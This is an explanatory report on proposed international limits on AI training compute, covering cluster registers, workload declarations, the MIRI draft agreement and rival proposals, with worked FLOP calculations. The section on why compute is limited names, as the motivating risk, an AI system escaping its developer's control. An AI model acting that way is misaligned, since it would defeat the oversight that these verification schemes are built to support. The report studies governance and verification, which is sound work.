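# Reporting on registered AI clusters to enforce international limits on training compute

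## What are a cluster register and a training-compute limit?

A cluster register is a list of the large sets of AI chips on a state's territory, including the chips' location, type and number. The state declares this list to an international inspectorate. A training-compute limit is a cap on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI system. Under several draft international agreements, the companies or agencies that run registered clusters would report what their chips compute, and inspectors would use the reports to check whether anyone had exceeded the limit. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force.

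The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the drafts in November 2025. MIRI is a US non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to catastrophe. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would sign first, other countries would join later, and a new Coalition Technical Body would carry out inspections.

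### Units and terms

The ceiling is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the rate at which a chip performs these operations. A training limit is a total amount, like litres of water, while a cluster's capacity is a rate, like litres per minute.

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second (990 TFLOP/s) in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At that rate, one chip would perform about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Real training jobs reach perhaps 40% of the rated speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. The estimates below assume 40%. The MIRI draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

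A cluster is a set of chips connected by links fast enough for them to work on one computation. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but the MIRI draft covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is about what a well-funded university lab owns and cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Training is any computation that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, a developer starts from random parameters and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. By that rule, pre-training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 18 days on 10,000 H100s. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with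 OpenAI's GPT-4.

Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Fine-tuning the same 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or around 30 hours on one H100, but reinforcement learning can take far more.

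Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. It takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from this model takes about a seventh of a second on one H100 at its rated speed. But a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute in a month and a half as the whole pre-training run, so a high FLOP total on a cluster doesn't prove that anyone trained a model there.

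### Four links: register, declarations, checks, limit

The register lists which chips exist. Operators submit workload declarations, which state what each cluster has computed or will compute. Checks test these declarations against evidence. The limit sets how much compute anyone may use for training.

Suppose an operator has a registered cluster of 4,000 H100s. Inspectors can calculate from the register that the cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in about a week. The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above that limit. The operator declares that the chips were used all month to answer customers' questions. Inspectors need a way to check this, because the cluster could have exceeded the agreed limit within the month.

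Without a register, even honest reports are of little use, because an operator can report truthfully on ten data centres and train in an eleventh. The MIRI draft would have states move covered chips into monitored facilities, few enough to watch, and track new chips from the factory onward. Tracking new chips is plausible because the supply chain is so narrow. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Chips already dispersed among buyers are harder to track, so for those the draft relies on short-notice "challenge inspections" and the two governments' own intelligence services.

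With a register but no declarations, inspectors would know where the chips are but very little about how they are used, because the same H100 can train a model one day and serve customers the next. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show what a declaration could contain, though their plan concerns a slowdown among AI companies and involves no treaty. Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses and publish totals from it. Every workload would have an entry listing the GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), the type of work, the user, the chip, the model and the data. In their two example disclosures, research to make models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute without the slowdown to 20% with it, a shift that a list of chips would not reveal. Serving customers takes 51% under the slowdown.

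Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their design is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With extra auditing, they think the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. That estimate rests on argument, and an error of that size suits a scheme based on shares of compute better than one based on absolute amounts. If 6% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s went unaccounted for, those 6,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in about five days, so a low ceiling needs far more exact checking than a pacing plan does.

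Finally, without the limit, the scheme would provide transparency but restrain nobody. An operator could declare a run of 10^27 FLOP, pass every check and break no rule. Transparency might still be worth having, and MIRI places mutual disclosure and advance notice of large runs before any binding limit in its suggested path to an agreement. The limit is also the easiest of the four to write down, which is a reason to be wary of any proposal that consists mostly of a number.

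### Why limit compute when the worry is capability?

The worry behind a training-compute limit is that an AI system could break into networks, help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control. A limit on those abilities would be a more natural rule, but they are hard to predict before training. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error at predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they cannot reliably forecast which skills will come with the lower error. Tests can find a dangerous skill only once the model has it, and by then someone can copy or steal the model.

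A developer can make a usable estimate of a training run's FLOP in advance, because the number of parameters and the amount of data have to be chosen before ordering the machine time. Large runs also need hardware that is hard to hide. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes over 30,000 H100s, which draw something like 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling. MIRI reasons similarly that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the draft controls the chips.

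A lower limit, however, can be exceeded with a smaller and less visible cluster. Performing 10^24 FLOP in the same 90 days takes about 325 H100s and half a megawatt, which fits in one machine room. This largely explains why the MIRI draft sets its cluster threshold as low as 16 H100-equivalents, which would need around five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an alternative to limits on training compute. Developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight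 equally likely tokens. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in their own post, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

A perplexity limit applies to the model itself, so developers could not evade it by getting more out of each FLOP. They could evade a compute limit that way, and the MIRI draft tries to compensate by restricting some research and letting the inspectorate revise the thresholds. But to measure perplexity, an inspector needs access to the model or a part-trained version of it, and the result depends on the test text. That may be manageable between companies under one government, but the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors query its best models. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

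The two approaches can be combined. In the MIRI draft, estimated compute determines which runs need approval before they start. The inspectorate can ask for model data at set points during a run and pause it if it considers the findings alarming.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No international agreement limited training compute in December 2026, and none of the autumn's reported diplomacy was about setting such a limit.

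Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the broadest initiative, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, 2026). They ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

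Eight days later President Trump and the heads of six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" or "SI" to "AI", called the accord "morally binding". *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, is more critical. Its author's team negotiated enforceable agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The accord's one-page text records what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, which is to put in place four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. Even if every company followed the advice, its auditors would have no agreed compute limit to check against.

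In late September, the United States and China, whose consent matters most for any limit, announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. The passages nearly match, apart from "SI" in one and "AI" in the other, and neither mentions compute or training.

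The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The most specific result came out afterwards, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The summit's joint document (APEC, 2026) is even less specific. It commends the forum's AI Initiative for 2026–2030 and reaffirms that APEC works by voluntary, non-binding principles.

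Trump used his remarks there to promise opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). The same article reports that Washington, acting alone, tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, closing a route by which China had been using them. This was the week's only hard measure on compute. Export controls of this kind, like a cluster register, rely on governments' ability to control hardware. But they are meant to keep chips from a rival, and they don't show either side what the other's chips are doing. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the two countries could build safeguards together, and added "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

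People who favour slowing AI development are also doubtful about international limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In September he had conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

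MIRI suggests that governments work toward its draft in stages. Each country first starts tracking its own AI chips and shares limited information. Countries then set up secure channels between officials, make periodic disclosures, and give advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on verifiable limits begin only after these steps. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the middle of that sequence, but the two governments did not announce the chip tracking that should come before it.

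## What do the published draft agreements require?

Few published proposals for an international compute limit are written as treaties, with numbered articles that a government could sign. The fullest is the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a commentary on each article. A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same compute limits but different institutions, and appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Miotti (2023) had already drafted a much shorter text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while at the AI company Conjecture. The other proposals compared here are essays, plans and policy papers, so their "requirements" are what their authors think an agreement should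 contain.

### The training limits in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft would require each state to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be reported and approved before they start. Smaller runs would not need a report.

Some developers were already using more training compute than the ceiling allows when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so training either model again from scratch would break the agreement.

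Running such models would remain legal. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of them, so no government can recall the copies. A government might still prevent large modifications, so the draft bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 240 billion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, and usually falls below the reporting threshold too.

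Article IV applies the 10^23 FLOP limit to every post-training run, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. A developer that pre-trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning would break the article as written, even though the total is half the general ceiling. Negotiators would need to choose one reading, because developers now use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning.

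The inspectorate could also authorise exceptions to the ceiling for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception could cover a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would each have a veto.

### What the register contains

Article V requires a cluster to be in a declared facility if its capacity is greater than 16 H100-equivalents and its chips either share a site, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are enough to meet this definition. Capacity is measured by computing rate, regardless of what the owner uses the machine for, and Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples.

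Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and give the inspectorate a register. The register must include:

- the location of the chips
- their type and quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the interconnects, meaning the links that join the chips.

Serial numbers would let an inspector match a particular chip to factory and sales records. The interconnects help determine how many chips can take part in one training run. A bare count of chips would give inspectors neither kind of information, and a state could satisfy it with any working hardware in the building.

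States must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, including transfers within their own borders, and wait for the inspectorate's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and notify the inspectorate as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the inspectorate has certified their destruction, so an operator cannot report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

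Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to stay where they are and remain privately owned after being declared. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The 120-day deadline looks tight because smaller clusters need new floor space before they can move, though intelligence services probably already know the largest sites. Scher and colleagues describe an alternative timetable in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the following 30 days. However, this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

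The limit is set at 16 H100s partly because, by Scher and colleagues' calculation, that many would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the ceiling. (The five years given earlier assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the rated speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, at 50%.) Hobbyists rarely own that many, and a violator with fewer would need even longer to reach the ceiling. The number is still a guess. According to If Anyone Builds It's annotations, 16 is twice the limit that the book describes as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues allow that the inspectorate might have to lower the limit to 8.

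The draft makes the register compulsory but not workload declarations. Article VII obliges states to accept continuous on-site verification of how their chips are used, and lets the inspectorate choose from methods that include operators' declarations, cameras, power measurements and re-running workloads. The inspectorate could in principle comply with the draft without ever asking operators what their clusters computed. The article also doesn't specify the form, frequency or level of detail of declarations.

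### Who would read the reports?

Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body would receive the register and reports on individual training runs, with the training code, training data and an estimate of the total FLOP for each run. The council supervising the body would at first have two members, the United States and China. The body would share information about declared runs with both governments.

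If Anyone Builds It would send the same reports to a different body, a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency would sit under a 15-seat council on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have designated seats. It would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, and a developer could treat 30 days without a response as approval. A Chinese company might well accept this arrangement and refuse the other, although both set the same FLOP limits.

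The MIRI draft leaves much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written. These would have to define an AI chip precisely, list the relevant chip-making equipment, and set out how to monitor a training run in progress, monitor chip factories and destroy chips under supervision. There is a precedent in nuclear inspections, whose details states agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The monitoring annex matters most for reporting, because the articles establish a right to monitor but specify little about what an operator would have to record.

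### What the other proposals would ban and record

Miotti's treaty has the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but bans much more. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that ceiling. Read literally, this would outlaw the existing models that the MIRI draft deliberately allows to keep running, including copies already on private computers. Starting at 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as security rules and outside audits.

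Miotti's treaty would require states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware to "relevant international authorities". It does not specify how large a concentration must be or when the report is due. Later negotiations would establish the enforcement agency and the protocol for letting independent evaluators into a country. The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but its definitions include no conversion for the shorter formats that developers mostly use for training, so a company could argue that a very large run in 16-bit numbers contains hardly any FLOP.

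In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) puts more weight on reporting compute than on locating clusters. He proposes one hard cap on the compute used to train a model and another on the speed at which an AI system may run. A standards organisation would define how to count compute. Developers would then tell a regulator in their own country how many FLOP they used to train and operate their models. The United States and China would each decide against building superintelligence, and an international agreement with verification would follow. For enforcement, Aguirre relies on the few companies that make AI chips, which could build limits into the hardware.

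*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would also rely heavily on chip makers, who would report how many high-performance chips they produce, with technical specifications and sales records. Later holders would report the chips' movements, ownership and declared use, and cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of customers who rent large amounts of compute. An international body, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would coordinate this. The plan also includes chips that stop working once they have used up a licensed quantity of FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the low-level software on the chip, could be ready within a year, but they expect skilled attackers to get around it. A tamper-resistant version needs several years of research.

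The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, sets a compute threshold above which auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. It would not ban training runs of any size outright, but a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The auditors would therefore get most of what they need from the developer, and knowing where its chips are would help them only a little.

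*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors, is at the other extreme. As Aguirre describes it, all frontier development would go through a single international entity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the plan includes a registry of chip locations, reports on compute use, licences for developers and official approval before training.

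### The thresholds compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compiled thresholds from eight proposals, four of which give figures. The table below starts from theirs and adds the two treaty texts they left out.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Reports, approval or licence from (FLOP) | Post-training | Rate limits (FLOP/s) | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Clusters declared above 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100-equivalents) | Draft text |
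| If Anyone Builds It | 10^24 | 10^22 | Banned above 10^23 | Same | Draft text |
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | No separate figure | None | Draft text |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 (uncertain) | None listed | None listed | None listed | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | None listed | Banned above 10^20, licence from 10^18 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for changes that increase capability | Banned above 10^19, licence from 10^17 | Koopmanschap and Barten |

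The column labeled "Miotti" in Koopmanschap and Barten's table refers to *A Narrow Path*, as their reference list confirms, and not to the compute-cap treaty. Andrea Miotti co-wrote both, and the two ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so a reader who quotes "Miotti's limit" from the table could attach the wrong number to the treaty.

Their table also lists 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. In their own paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the figure only as an example of a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny". Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may reflect what the team had in mind, but it is weak evidence that they proposed a ban at 10^25 FLOP.

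The rates don't all measure the same thing. The MIRI draft's 16 H100-equivalents refers to the capacity of a set of chips, whether or not they are switched on. Aguirre's cap limits the speed of an AI system in operation. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, but a company could presumably own more than that, provided no single system ran faster than the cap.

Other proposals fall in between. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They also note that international proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than domestic rules. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not ban any model for exceeding a compute threshold.

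### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is meant to stop general AI from getting more capable, starting now. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and that a ceiling set too low would block some useful products, while one set too high could be fatal. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once one does, governments have to control inference as well, which is much more intrusive. They want a margin, too, in case better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

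Arms agreements have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, and START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. These treaties are a precedent for the principle, but the comparison is weaker for AI models, because a model with public parameters can run for as long as anyone keeps a copy, while a scrapped warship can't be used again.

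Aguirre's cap has a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence while companies go on building powerful tools that people can control. For systems below the cap, he proposes strict legal liability and safety standards that rise with risk. He concedes that his limits might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent human-level general AI. He accepts this mostly for practical reasons, since a high cap affects a few large companies and their biggest clusters and so needs less surveillance and political will.

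The disagreement is partly about strategy and partly about how dangerous models trained with between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP are. The low ceiling gives up a great deal for little benefit if these models are tolerable with good regulation, but the high ceiling comes too late if one of them could automate AI research. Dozens of models in that range were in use by 2025 without a catastrophe, which counts somewhat against the more alarming view. This is weaker evidence about next year's models, which will be more capable for the same FLOP.

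The high cap of 10^27 FLOP, intended for future training runs, would also soon restrict current ones. No publicly known run had reached that total when Aguirre published his essay in March 2025. A cluster of 300,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would reach it in a little over three months, and the largest clusters are now roughly that size.

The high ceiling is much easier to enforce. A few hundred H100s in one machine room can pass 10^24 FLOP within months, but a violator would need about 80,000 of them, and as much power as a small town uses, to pass 10^27 within a year.

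### Criticisms of the MIRI draft

The most direct objection to a register is that inspectors could not find the clusters missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how much harder sites are to detect as they get smaller. Above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One automatic classifier recognised every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning, and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

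Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the smallest of these could exceed the MIRI ceiling in about three days. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters below 100 chips may be quite hard to find, and would rely on sales records, legal duties to report, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. These tools are reasonable for a government that wants to find chips on its own territory, but much weaker when the government itself is hiding them. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation alone may not give enough assurance in that case. This seems to be the most serious problem with such a low ceiling. The draft proposes to address it with short-notice inspections and foreign intelligence,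 but it is hard to assess from public information how well these would work.

Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity rather than a scientific law, so a FLOP limit may track risk poorly. To keep compute useful as a proxy, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This is probably the draft's most contentious provision, and they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". But by the estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so without the ban the ceiling would fairly quickly stop limiting capability. A lasting halt at 10^24 FLOP therefore more or less requires the research ban, though inspectors will find research harder to monitor than chips.

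The agreement would concentrate AI hardware in monitored buildings and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse both. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspectorate. People who think superintelligence is close will find this persuasive, but others will see the surveillance as a definite harm with a speculative benefit.

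An opposite criticism is that the draft is too permissive, since it lets states keep their chips. A state that left the agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month, which gives other governments little time to react. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the hardware so that people could keep using existing models, and they rely on close monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement to deter states from leaving.

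## Does declaring capacity limit anything by itself?

The register lists each cluster's speed, from which anyone can calculate the most training it could have completed by a given date. For a small cluster, that maximum is a real limit, because reaching 10^24 FLOP would take years. A large cluster could reach that total in an afternoon, so registration doesn't limit its training unless inspectors also learn what the chips were doing.

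### Capacity multiplied by time

The largest training run that a cluster can complete follows from one multiplication:

largest run (FLOP) = declared capacity (FLOP/s) × utilisation × elapsed time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. Setting it to 1 gives a bound that no operator can beat. Scher and colleagues use 50%, which they consider realistic but optimistic. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's rated speed is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Under these assumptions, sixteen H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP each second, so they take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

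The table applies the same assumptions to larger clusters. Under these assumptions, each chip is 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier examples, which used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The last row is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It has the most compute of any site in *Data Centers*, a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (MIRI reporting threshold) | Time to 10^23 (MIRI post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 (MIRI ceiling) | Time to 10^27 (ceiling in Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*) |
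|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 7 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 11 minutes | 8 days |

The shortest times are theoretical because starting a job on a million chips takes longer than seven seconds, and a run that small could not use all the chips efficiently. Colossus 2 may also contain several separate clusters.

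The formula needs the type of chip as well as the number of chips. Epoch AI counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so an inspector who treated each one as an H100 would underestimate a TPUv7 cluster's computing capacity by more than half.

### When capacity alone is enough

The MIRI draft relies on the bound mainly for clusters outside the register. Scher and colleagues consider it "somewhat impractical" to spend two years on a secret training run with 16 undeclared H100s. But an unregistered owner could use the same 16 chips to modify an existing model and exceed the post-training limit in 73 days. Halving the cluster threshold to eight chips, which the draft allows for, would increase the time to about five months.

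The bound also keeps rising for as long as the agreement lasts, which MIRI's researchers think could be decades. An owner can save a half-trained model and resume training later. Small capacity therefore delays a violation more than it prevents one, though few people would spend two years training a model that would be out of date when finished.

Declared capacity can rule out a violation only for clusters below a certain size, which depends on how often the register is updated. The MIRI draft requires a new register at least every 90 days. Under the table's assumptions, reaching the 10^24 FLOP ceiling takes about 280,000 H100-hours, which a cluster of 130 H100s can supply in 90 days. A smaller cluster can't pass the ceiling between two updates, although it could over several. A violation would use 13% of the quarter's chip-hours on a cluster of 1,000 H100s, but only 0.13% on one of 100,000.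 That is less than three hours of the larger cluster's time, which its operator could falsely report as maintenance.

The same 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which is longer than the gap between updates. Declared capacity alone would then give inspectors some protection against most of the world's clusters, but not against a site like Colossus 2.

Declarations were better evidence of compliance with older arms treaties. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their capital ships with the tonnage of each. Because the treaty limited tonnage, an accurate inventory provided most of the evidence needed to show compliance. An accurate list of chips doesn't provide that much evidence of compliance with the MIRI draft, which limits what people do with the chips.

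### Ceilings on cluster speed

Some proposals would limit capacity itself. Aguirre would ban AI systems faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path* would ban those faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. Both would also prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. If an agreement applied these speed limits to training clusters, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would take about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at full rated speed, and a cluster at the lower limit would take a little over three years. At 50% utilisation, both times would double.

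Aguirre's thresholds for licences start at 10^18 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, so a cluster running at the first would again take 116 days to reach the second. Those in *A Narrow Path* start at 10^17 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, so it would again take about three years.

A delay of 116 days leaves time for one register update and a short-notice inspection, but very little for governments to debate the findings and agree on a response. Three years is long enough for repeated inspections, sanctions and negotiation. It probably also removes most of the temptation to exceed the limit, since a developer would have to commit a whole cluster to one design for three years while chips and methods improved.

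Neither speed ceiling would keep training under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s passes that limit in under three hours, and one running at 10^19 FLOP/s passes it in 28 hours. An agreement would have to cap clusters at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the 8-bit speed of 16 H100s, for a cluster at full speed to need a year to reach the limit. Small AI services could run within such a cap, but the largest ones need far more chips. If an agreement sets a low training limit and leaves those services running, it has to allow large clusters and provide for checks on how they are used.

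A speed ceiling also fails if a developer can combine clusters. Ten clusters running together at Aguirre's ceiling would reach 10^27 FLOP in 12 days. The ceiling would have to cover all the chips that one developer could link, which is roughly how the MIRI draft defines a cluster.

The largest existing sites far exceed both ceilings. Even in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2's rated speed is about 15 times Aguirre's ceiling and 150 times the one in *A Narrow Path*. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest site by compute on Epoch AI's list, has 769,000 H100-equivalents, which puts it at more than seven times Aguirre's ceiling. States would have to split these sites into clusters that can't exchange much data, slow the chips down, or switch most of them off.

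The MIRI draft gives its institutions similar powers without setting a general speed ceiling. The inspectorate could restrict how fast chips run, and chips would have to be powered off when it can't verify their use. The council above it could cap how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no state builds up enough spare capacity to break from the agreement quickly. Powered-off chips add nothing to the bound as long as inspectors keep checking that they are off.

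### What a bare register still provides

Even without any reports on use, a register gives inspectors a baseline. They can visit a listed building, count the chips and check the serial numbers against the register. Because large clusters must be registered, finding one in an unlisted building is enough to establish a violation, and inspectors don't need to show that anyone trained a model there.

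*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research institute RAND, distinguishes declarations of who owns chips from declarations of what the chips do. An operator can hide a violation by misusing a declared cluster or building an undeclared one. The register helps detect both because it establishes how much chip use the operator has to explain and which sites count as undeclared.

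The second use of a register is therefore to provide a total that reported use must account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI paper, describes how this would work. A data centre records what its chips do, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

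Suppose a cluster of 1,000 H100s has been on the register for 90 days. That gives it 2.16 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 2 million of those, 160,000 are unaccounted for. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 280,000 chip-hours, so nobody could have completed one on this cluster in that period. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours over the same period, and inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.8% of them to rule out such a run.

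An operator could also split a prohibited run between unexplained hours on a registered cluster and a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as halving the amount that each check may leave unexplained. If the allowance were halved to 140,000 chip-hours, the cluster of 1,000 H100s would no longer pass.

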